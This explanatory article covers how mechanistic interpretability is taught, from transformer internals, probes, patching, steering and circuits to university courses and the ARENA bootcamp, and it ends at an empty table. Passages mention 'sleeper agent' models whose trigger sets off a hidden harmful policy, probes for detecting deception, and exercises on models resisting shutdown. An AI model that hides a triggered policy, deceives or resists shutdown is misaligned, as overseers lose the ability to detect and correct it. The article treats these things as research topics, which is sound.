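# Teaching mechanistic interpretability in university courses and structured curricula

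## What students of mechanistic interpretability have to learn

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal states of trained neural networks represent and which parts of the networks cause which behaviour. The subject exists because even the engineers who build a network cannot tell from its numerical weights how it arrives at an answer. They choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mechanistic" only for work that supplies causal evidence about a model's internals, while other researchers apply it to any study that describes those internals.

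Much of the early teaching took place outside universities, in bootcamps and free online guides. By 2025 and 2026 universities were running graduate courses. Students in all of these settings need to learn roughly the same things: how a transformer turns text into a prediction, and a few methods for inspecting that process or changing it partway through.

### From tokens to a prediction

The transformer is the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a transformer language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units into which software first splits the text, and they are often smaller than words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Colosseum" is four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

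The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running state, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that state instead of overwriting it. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and the activations for a prompt form a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

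Each layer has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. It then adds the result to the residual stream. Because a head can't use later positions, attention in "The Eiffel Tower is in" can carry information from "Tower" to "in" but not from "in" to "Tower".

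The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, whereas MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

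$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Applied across all the layers, these equations make the final state equal to the sum of the initial token vector and every component's output. Much of the field relies on this fact. Because a head's contribution is one term in the sum, a researcher can isolate it, measure it or replace it with another.

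Lastly, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To produce a whole sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Methods that read a state

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques into two groups. Observational techniques read a state from the computation without changing it, which gives evidence about what the model represents. Interventional techniques alter an activation and measure the change in the output, which gives evidence about what the model uses. Many of the field's warnings concern researchers who drew conclusions about use from evidence about representation.

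A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from one layer, each with a label, such as whether the input sentence was true or false. Training produces a set of weights, and the probe's accuracy is measured on examples held back from training. High accuracy shows that a linear function can recover the property from the layer, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A common check, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. For example, a probe that scored 90 per cent on real labels and 85 per cent on random ones would be weak evidence about what the layer represents.

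Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and co-workers on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. A linear detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning it almost always ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one. The researchers built it from contrasting pairs as generic as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no. Such a detector can serve as an alarm, but it explains little about how the hidden policy works.

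The logit lens requires no training. The researcher applies the unembedding to an activation from an intermediate layer, computing $W_U h_\ell$, and gets a ranked list of tokens. In an example from Northeastern University's *Week 1* tutorial, the top token after "Miles Davis plays the" is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet". The output is so easy to read that students may read too much into it. The method assumes that an intermediate state has the same format as a final one, which is often false in the early layers. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it too shows only what someone can extract from a state. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer rank near the top by the final layer, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a token.

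Both methods require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, either by labelling a property or by accepting the model's vocabulary as the list of candidates. To avoid this, the researcher needs some idea of the units in which a model stores information. The field calls these units features, meaning properties of the input that the model represents internally. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Directions can outnumber dimensions if they are allowed to overlap. This is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features.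 In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small networks store more extra features as the features become sparser (more rarely active), and that the directions form shapes such as pentagons. A pentagon fits five features into two dimensions with 72 degrees between neighbouring directions, so a reading along one direction also picks up about 0.31 of whatever is active along its neighbour. This does little harm if the two features seldom occur together. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

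The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, separate network. An activation goes in, and an encoder converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the few directions that remain. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ the list of strengths and $\lambda$ the price of using features. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary eight times as large, there are 32,768 directions to choose from, and common settings keep between 32 and 150 of them active at once. To find out what a direction stands for, people (or, these days, language models) look at the passages that activate it most strongly and propose a label.

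An SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for, but these are only candidates. Training can split one concept across several directions, duplicate a feature or leave some features permanently inactive, and a second run from a different random initialization may produce a somewhat different dictionary. Even when a feature has a plausible label, someone has to intervene on it to test whether the model uses it.

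### Methods that change a state

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. The usual illustration comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and saves the activations.
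2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the prompt is again "The Colosseum is in", but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run and lets the model finish from there.

If the third run favours "Paris", the transplanted activation carried enough information to change which city the model gives for the landmark. Lincroft and colleagues show such a case in their browser tool, which they built for and tested on people without a machine-learning background. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. Moving that state into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

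Most patches do something less clear-cut, so researchers need a scale. The standard one starts from the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, and expresses the patch's effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The logits below are invented for the purpose of the calculation.

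| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Eiffel Tower) | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Corrupted (Colosseum) | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Patched (Colosseum, one activation replaced) | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The effect is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this one activation recovers three quarters of the gap. A patch that does nothing scores 0 and a full recovery scores 1. A negative score means the patch pushed the answer further towards "Rome". Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference to raw probability partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

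A researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position and plots the scores. Some of the results follow from the architecture. Replacing the landmark's token vectors before the first layer recreates the Eiffel Tower prompt, so the effect is 1. Replacing the vector for "in" at that stage changes nothing, because it is the same in both prompts. Replacing the state at "in" after the last layer gives 1 again. The experiment is meant to find where, between the first and last layers, the information moves from the landmark to the end of the sentence.

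The three runs above copy clean activations into a corrupted prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean prompt and tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a component works only when heads A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If the component needs only one of the two heads, restoring either is enough, and damaging just one makes no difference. Denoising is also weaker evidence than the word "sufficient" suggests. A component late in the network already reflects everything upstream of it, so restoring it can bring back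 the answer without revealing the earlier components that did most of the computation.

The choice of prompts also limits the result. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum can reveal the parts of the model that handle which landmark is named, but not the parts that detect that the sentence asks for a location, because those do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the English Colosseum sentence with an Italian one to find where the model stores the language of the prompt. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

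In activation patching, the way a prompt is corrupted can change the conclusion. Some earlier work added random noise to the subject of the sentence instead of replacing it with another subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, suggesting that the middle MLPs store the fact, but the peak nearly disappeared when they used another subject. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, though they don't claim that the earlier results are illusory.

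Steering also changes an activation, but its aim is to alter the text the model produces. The researcher collects activations under two contrasting conditions, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $v$, which the researcher adds to the activation in a new run at a chosen strength $\alpha$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides by Geiger, illustrates this with the question "How was your sister's wedding?" and the replies "Wonderful!" and "Horrible." The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a steering vector, which gives a quick causal test of the direction the probe found. If the behaviour shifts reliably, the direction influences it. This does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour, since the added vector may disturb several features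 at once or work through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. A vector that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers assemble this explanation largely by patching. They start with a behaviour and a set of prompts that elicit it, run many interventions, and draw the result as a diagram.

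The standard teaching case is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues analysed in GPT-2 small in 2022. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, the text ends at "Mary gave the milk to", and the model supplies "John". Northeastern University's *Week 8* tutorial describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Patching one head at a time can miss parts of this circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did so and scored the heads by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. The original work relied on path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another without changing the first component's other effects.

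A finished circuit should pass two tests. Disabling it should damage the behaviour, and keeping it while corrupting everything else should preserve the behaviour. Few circuits pass both cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance. One reason is redundancy. When researchers disable a name mover head, a backup head takes over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the experiment detected only the remaining 0.3 and made the head look far less important than it was.

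### Where people learn this

Few courses cover all of these methods equally. The description of Stanford's CS 221M lists probing, steering and SAEs, but the course schedule has no session on the logit lens. The schedule for a course at Northeastern University (2026) has weeks on the logit lens, steering, patching, probes and circuits, but includes SAEs only through Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features.

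Both are credit courses with prerequisites and a final project. Northeastern expects students to know linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch, and they work in teams towards a publishable paper. A reading group has fewer requirements. In UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), graduate students met weekly from January to May to discuss one or two papers, with one session each on patching, steering and SAEs.

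Bootcamps teach the material in a short period of full-time practice. The best known, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in London, has participants rebuild results from published papers step by step, and its exercises are free online. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend ARENA to readers who need an introduction to the field. People who can't attend a course or bootcamp can use self-study guides, which list readings and exercises, often ARENA's, and include advice on when to stop studying and start running experiments.

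## The first courses and the two research communities behind them

In January 2020, shortly before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public, MIT ran a practicum on "how to understand a network after it is trained". The course page, *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020), lists seven 90-minute sessions between 17 and 30 January, with places for 30 students. Each session combined recent papers with a lab on real models. Students needed some Python and experience training models, because the course spent little time on training.

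### What MIT taught in 2020

The first lab used decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images, so a network can do very well in training without learning to read digits. This made the lab a good opening for a session on whether anyone needs to know how a network works if its accuracy is high.

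The second session covered saliency methods, which score each pixel or word of an input by how much it affects the prediction. The third session was the closest to a present-day course. According to the lab outline, SIDN-IAP's *global-model-repr*, students had 15 minutes to load a pretrained language model, extract its activations for a set of sentences and train a linear probe to predict parts of speech from them. They then repeated this for every layer, tried a non-linear probe, and ran the random-label check that Hewitt and Liang had published a few months earlier.

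The other half of that lab dealt with images. Students ran pictures of scenes through a classifier and collected the ones that most strongly activated each unit. They then used a second network, which labels the objects in a picture, to count how often a unit's activity coincided with a particular kind of object. This gave the unit a candidate meaning. They did the same with a GAN, a network that generates pictures, and then moved from correlation to a causal test by intervening on the units. If a unit helps draw trees, for example, switching it off should remove trees from the picture.

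Only this session dealt mainly with internal states. The other four covered adversarial examples, bias and fairness, interactive tools, and natural-language explanations. The schedule doesn't include transformer circuits, activation patching, the logit lens or sparse autoencoders, but the instructors could hardly have included them. The blog post that introduced the logit lens and the first papers to apply activation patching to neural networks came out later in 2020, and researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023.

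### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two groups of researchers who came to study the same models by different routes. The older group, in natural language processing, published analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks from about 2016. They studied mostly recurrent networks at first and moved to transformers when the rest of their field did. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 ACL, the field's main conference, gave interpretability its own track. By then the group had probes, studies of single neurons and analyses of attention, and a critical literature on each. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-taught MIT's session on probing, belonged to this group.

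The newer group started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on images. He and his colleagues at OpenAI used the term in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted saliency maps, and one senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability research because of them. The doubts had some basis. Julius Adebayo, an instructor in MIT's saliency session, was the lead author of a 2018 paper on sanity checks for saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite that paper among the sources of the growing scepticism.

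In computer vision, then, the new term marked a real change of method. In 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to the AI company Anthropic, the thread turned to language models. The older group had by then spent about five years relating the behaviour of language models to their layers and components. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' methods continued this work and that the real difference between the groups was cultural. Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk, which a better understanding of the models might reduce.

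This history left the word "mechanistic" with four senses. The table's first two columns give Saphra and Wiegreffe's definitions, and the other two show how they apply to exercises from MIT's third session.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Probing for parts of speech | Intervening on a GAN's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that explains a network through causal mechanisms in its intermediate states | No | Yes |
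| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

The standard example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads find an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that followed it. A few researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation has to trace the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would not meet that definition, including the induction-head explanation, which doesn't cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how it produces "B" once it has attended to the right place.

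Classifying papers by the cultural senses of the term can give results that no definition of the method would. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper known as ROME, which used it to locate and edit facts in a language model. Yet he classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic.

By 2023 the newer group was publishing at academic conferences, and the older group complained publicly that the newer one was reinventing known tools. Belinkov wrote that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. Many researchers in the older group still adopted the term "mechanistic". The new community had money, energy and the interest of prospective students, and using the term was a way to join its discussions.

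Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the perspective of the older community. Both were publishing on the interpretability of language models by 2019, and much of their evidence for the quarrel consists of social media posts. Still, they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Readers can easily check their chronology against the publication dates. The claim that only culture separated the groups is more debatable, because by their own account the newer group put far more weight on circuits.

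### Why the newer community taught itself

Until mid-2023, most of the newer group's research appeared on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed publishing it at all because they thought the findings could speed up dangerous capabilities. A lecturer who compiled a reading list from conference proceedings would have missed nearly all of this work, and many researchers in the older group did not know the newer community existed. People who wanted to join it often came from outside machine learning and lacked the background that a graduate seminar assumes. These circumstances help explain why the community trained its own recruits.

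From 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) was a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. The nonprofit Redwood Research ran MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for people interested in AI alignment. In the winter of 2022–23 it also ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which participants researched transformers in parallel. They proposed mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour and evaluated them with causal scrubbing, Redwood's procedure for stating and testing such hypotheses. Redwood said one reason for the work was to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. By then Nanda had left Anthropic, where he had worked with Olah. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda was doing independent research and producing resources to help the field grow.

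The older community was also teaching in its own departments. In autumn 2022, a few months before REMIX, the University at Buffalo offered a graduate seminar on probing language models. The syllabus, *Advanced Topics in Computational Linguistics* (Jacobs, 2022), moves from syntax through multilingual models, word meaning, fine-tuning and bias to the geometry of word vectors. Weekly paper reviews in the ACL conference format made up 40 per cent of the grade. The schedule included no papers from the Circuits thread, but it did include a 2021 causal analysis of how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, a question close to those REMIX participants were asking about GPT-2 small. Both groups of students were learning to explain the same kind of model, but they may not have heard of each other's literature.

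### From single lectures to whole courses

Most university students in these years probably encountered interpretability in a lecture or two of a broader course. At Stanford, Hewitt's *Model Analysis and Explanation* (2023) was lecture 18 of the course on language processing with deep learning. He covered diagnostic test sets, saliency, attention heads and probes, with the usual warning that a probe does not show what information a model uses. He mentioned causal studies only briefly, calling them "Interesting and harder!" A later lecture for an introductory course at the University of Amsterdam, ILLC's *Intro to Interpretability*, presents finding circuits and locating facts as standard ways to answer questions about a model.

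Whole seminars appeared at several German universities in 2024. At Saarland University, Huang (2024) put the two literatures on one reading list. Students read about random-label controls for probes and how BERT's layers mirror a traditional language-processing pipeline. They also read about the indirect object circuit, Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformers, and sparse autoencoders, the subject of two Anthropic papers on the list. Students who wrote a term paper had to investigate an interpretability question independently, and Huang recommended validating findings quantitatively to show they were not illusory.

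That autumn, Riemenschneider (2024) taught a Heidelberg seminar called *Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose session on history covered one paper from 2022 and one from 2023. At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Ostermann and Skachkova's *Recent Advances in Mechanistic Interpretability* presented the subject as a branch of explainable AI and began its list of methods with a 2020 study of gender bias in language models. Gemulla and Brinkmann's (2024) seminar at Mannheim had places for twelve students, each of whom surveyed one area, such as probing or steering, and then examined a single topic within it.

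In the United States, the University of Southern California (USC) taught mechanistic interpretability as part of *The Science of Large Language Models*, a course on language models as objects of scientific study (Jia, 2024). Seven classes covered models' internals, and the rest of the term covered their outward behaviour and training data. The seven classes began with probing and reading hidden states as words, then moved on to factual knowledge, truthfulness, sparse autoencoders and circuits. For the last class, students were assigned a paper arguing that a form of patching can produce illusions, along with a published reply to it.

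Students presented the papers in assigned roles. The "archaeologist" had to compare the day's paper with at least three earlier ones, including at least one that it did not cite. Jia does not connect this rule with the dispute between the two communities, but it trains the habit that Belinkov and others found lacking.

Universities moved towards dedicated courses unevenly. In spring 2025, Northeastern University's general deep-learning course still had only one class titled "Mechanistic interpretability", on 1 April, with ROME as the reading. Guest sessions on in-context learning and model editing followed within ten days. The instructor, David Bau, had co-taught the lab on probes and GAN units at MIT five years earlier. *Syllabus for CS 7150 Spring 2025* (Bau, 2025) lists probes, the logit lens and causal traces among the concepts students should know by the end of the course, but they were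 not on the midterm. In the same term, Brown University offered a whole course, *Interpretability of Language Models* (2025), covering causal interventions, probing, input attribution and mechanistic interpretability, along with the history of the field.

Several more courses began in autumn 2025. Wiegreffe, who had co-written the history of the two communities, taught one at the University of Maryland, described in *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Language Model Interpretability* (2025). Boston University started a seminar in September. At Tel Aviv University, Geva and Gottesman (2025), in *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, credited their course's format partly to Jia's course and partly to an earlier role-playing seminar by Alec Jacobson and Colin Raffel. Courses at other universities emphasised practical work. Saarland University's *Implementing Mechanistic Interpretability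 in NLP* (2025) paired weekly methods sessions with an independent project, and in Amsterdam Carcassi (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, moved students into group projects after one week of lectures and presentations.

The DFKI seminar also ran again, and its revised reading list gives some idea of how fast the material was changing. Ostermann and al Ghussin kept the earlier papers and added others, including one that found that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do, and one arguing that the autoencoders steer well if the researcher picks the right features.

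In spring 2026, Northeastern University offered two dedicated courses, the one described earlier and *Actionable Interpretability*. That same spring, Stanford began CS 221M and Berkeley ran its reading group. The table below lists the dates of the main courses. It includes only courses with public pages, so it cannot show which university was first.

| Dates | Course | Place of interpretability |
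|---|---|---|
| 17–30 January 2020 | MIT | Whole practicum |
| August–December 2022 | Jacobs, Buffalo | Whole seminar, on probing |
| Winter 2023 | Hewitt, Stanford | One lecture |
| April–July 2024 | Huang, Saarland | Whole seminar |
| August–December 2024 | Jia, USC | Seven classes |
| October 2024–February 2025 | Riemenschneider, Heidelberg | Whole seminar |
| January–April 2025 | Bau, Northeastern | One class and two related guest sessions |
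| Spring 2025 | Brown University | Whole course |
| From 2 September 2025 | Boston University | Whole seminar |
| Autumn 2025 | Wiegreffe, Maryland | Whole course |
| 20 October 2025–31 March 2026 | Saarland University | Whole software project |
| 26 October 2025–25 January 2026 | Geva and Gottesman, Tel Aviv | Whole course |
| Spring 2026 | Northeastern University | Two whole courses |
| Spring 2026 | UC Berkeley | Whole reading group |
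| From 30 March 2026 | Stanford | Whole course |

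## ARENA: a bootcamp built on replicating papers

ARENA grew out of MLAB, a bootcamp that Redwood Research held twice in 2022. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* announced three weeks of teaching in January, with a curriculum by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Twenty-eight people took part. In Redwood Research's call for the August session, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment bootcamp*, Shlegeris wrote that participants would implement small things in a carefully planned order, instead of reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones, so that they would find out much sooner whether they had got something right.

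Redwood Research has no plans for a third MLAB, but much of the early material in ARENA, which Callum McDougall founded, is based on MLAB's exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on ARENA's second iteration in May and June 2023, write that they also drew on Jacob Hilton's deep-learning curriculum and based much of the interpretability chapter on Neel Nanda's open-source material. ARENA kept MLAB's small steps, but in the interpretability chapter students who complete them often reproduce the results of a published paper.

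### One taught week

In summer 2026 ARENA ran for five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June, in a London office that it shares with several AI safety organisations. The first week, on the fundamentals of neural networks, was optional. The second week covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability, the third covered reinforcement learning, and the fourth covered evaluations of language models. Participants spent the last week on projects. On most taught days they heard a lecture in the morning and then worked through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Of 571 applicants, 26 finished the programme.

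Interpretability used to have a larger share of the course, taking up eight of the 24 days of taught material in 2023. O'Rourke and McDougall thought it a good subject for beginners, because experiments give quick feedback and don't require much prior knowledge or computing power, but they wanted a more balanced course. They also believed the field was so popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material.

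By 2026 the time had shrunk to five days while the material had grown. Some of the summer participants reported that they and others had got only about halfway through it. ARENA told applicants for its October 2026 iteration that they would complete a core of exercises and then choose from a large optional set. Other groups also use the material selectively. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free course on 14 Saturdays from November 2026, has each student work through the sections of ARENA that suit their goals.

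### The chapter in order

Students begin by writing their own version of GPT-2 one component at a time, training a transformer, and writing the code that samples text from it. This is the only set of exercises McDougall recommends as preparation for every later topic.

Students next learn TransformerLens, a Python library that Nanda created for looking inside language models. It loads a pretrained model such as GPT-2 and gives every intermediate activation a name. A student can run a prompt and save all the activations with one command. To change an activation, the student writes a hook, a short function that the library runs partway through the computation. Activation patching then takes only a few lines of code.

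Students first use the library to study induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose the text contains "lamp seven" and, some way on, "lamp" again. Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "seven":

1. At "seven", a previous token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and writes information about "lamp" into the residual stream.
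2. At the second "lamp", the induction head's query matches positions that carry this information, so the head attends to "seven".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "seven".

The mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first one's output. Researchers usually test for it with a repeated string of random tokens. The patterns of ordinary language don't help predict these tokens, so a model that does well on the repeat is probably copying from the first occurrence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this test on two heads in GPT-2 small and found that both attended to the right place and raised the right logit.

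The chapter then turns to representations. In the set on linear probes, students replicate a paper by Marks and Tegmark, who found that a linear boundary cleanly separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Students then move on to Apollo Research's work on detecting deception with probes. The chapter next covers superposition and sparse autoencoders.

The newest method in this part of the chapter is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Most of the exercises on it follow the notebook that its developers published. In a longer exercise, students start with the base model and the small set of extra weights that turns it into an oracle, and write their own code to insert the activations. An oracle's answer is one model's output about another, so it needs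 to be checked by other means even though it reads like an explanation.

The last part covers circuits. Students work through the indirect object circuit and then attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached its output on a single prompt. The nodes include features, and each edge estimates how much one node contributed to another. Students first build a graph from scratch by attaching hooks, running backward passes to find how much a small change in one node would alter the next, and pruning the weak connections. They then use *circuit-tracer*, a library that automates these steps.

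McDougall released the exercises on probes, oracles and attribution graphs in early 2026, among eight new sets that each contain one or two days of material. ARENA called this its biggest expansion so far. He also split the old set on sparse autoencoders, which had become very long, moving individual features under representations and the connections between features under circuits. The other five new sets form a separate chapter called Alignment Science, on topics such as why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly, and whether a model that resists being shut down is misaligned or merely confused. Several of these sets use interpretability methods. In the one on personas, for instance, students find a direction that separates assistant-like characters from more fantastical ones, then steer the model along it.

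McDougall says that the sets in the new chapter have no strict dependencies, which helps people who want only one topic. The chapter may be harder for someone reading from start to finish. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026) rated the material 9 out of 10 but found the order of the sections confusing in places.

### How McDougall makes an exercise

McDougall builds his exercises on existing material. For the indirect object exercises, he started with a notebook by Nanda that is now the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* in the TransformerLens library's documentation. For superposition, he used a notebook that Anthropic published with its paper. His exercises on function vectors, which are activations that carry a task such as "give the antonym" from one prompt to another, began with a demonstration of a second library, nnsight. For these, he mostly had to work from the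 function vectors paper itself, with help from some of the people who wrote it.

He then replicates the main results and writes himself explanations between code blocks whenever he has to work something out. For all three sets, he did most of this in a single intense weekend. He puts nearly all the code into short functions with many comments, partly so students can follow the solutions later and partly because it forces him to decide what the separate steps are.

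Lastly, he turns the notebook into exercises. Students typically get a function's name, a description of its inputs and outputs, and a test for the finished code. McDougall decides what to leave for them to write by looking back at his own replication. If he needed a particular idea to write a block of code, he tries to make an exercise that tests that idea alone. If he got stuck, the solution probably becomes a hint. While working on function vectors, he drew a diagram to understand how extracting a vector in one run and inserting it in a second differs from doing both at once. The diagram went into the course, along with a new exercise in which students convert the first version into the second.

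He also wants each section to end with something to look at, such as a plot or text from the model, instead of a message that the tests passed.

He chooses topics that researchers are currently working on, that teach both theory and programming, and that don't need much computing power. He gives causal tracing, a form of activation patching known from the ROME paper, as an example of a topic he left out. It had been influential, but he didn't consider it a particularly active area. He also expected students to find it unsatisfying, because it requires carefully following an exact algorithm and contains few distinct ideas. The obvious model to use was a bracket classifier that Redwood had studied, but Redwood's account was long and specific to that model. These last reasons fit causal scrubbing, Redwood's procedure for testing hypotheses, much better than causal tracing, so he may have meant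 causal scrubbing.

Choosing active topics keeps the course close to current research. It also means that a method can be dropped because researchers have lost interest in it, even if no one has shown that it fails.

### Worked exercise: the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied prompts such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and the text stops at "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". They chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus that of the repeated subject (John). GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as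 probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases.

That figure slightly overstates the model's performance, because the logit difference ignores every token except the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7 per cent, probably because its scoring requires the right name to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary.

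To find the heads responsible, the student needs a more selective tool than activation patching. Replacing one head's output also changes what every later head reads, so the measured effect mixes the head's own contribution with its influence on others. Path patching separates the two:

1. Run the original prompt and a counterpart that has the same wording but three unrelated names. Save the activations from both.
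2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, such as the final state of the residual stream.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the counterpart, while holding all other heads at their original values. The change can now reach the receiver directly or through MLPs, but not through another head.
4. Let the model finish normally from the receiver onwards, and measure how far the logit difference has moved.

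With the final state as the receiver, patching any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second the head). These heads attended mainly to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues suspected that they copied whatever name they attended to. To check, they passed the state at a name through the part of the head that determines its output and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

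These are the name mover heads. Next, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver, to find out which heads influence where the name movers attend. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8, then repeated the procedure from those to find earlier ones. The investigation therefore runs backwards through the model, but the table follows the order in which the model computes.

| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
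|---|---|---|---|
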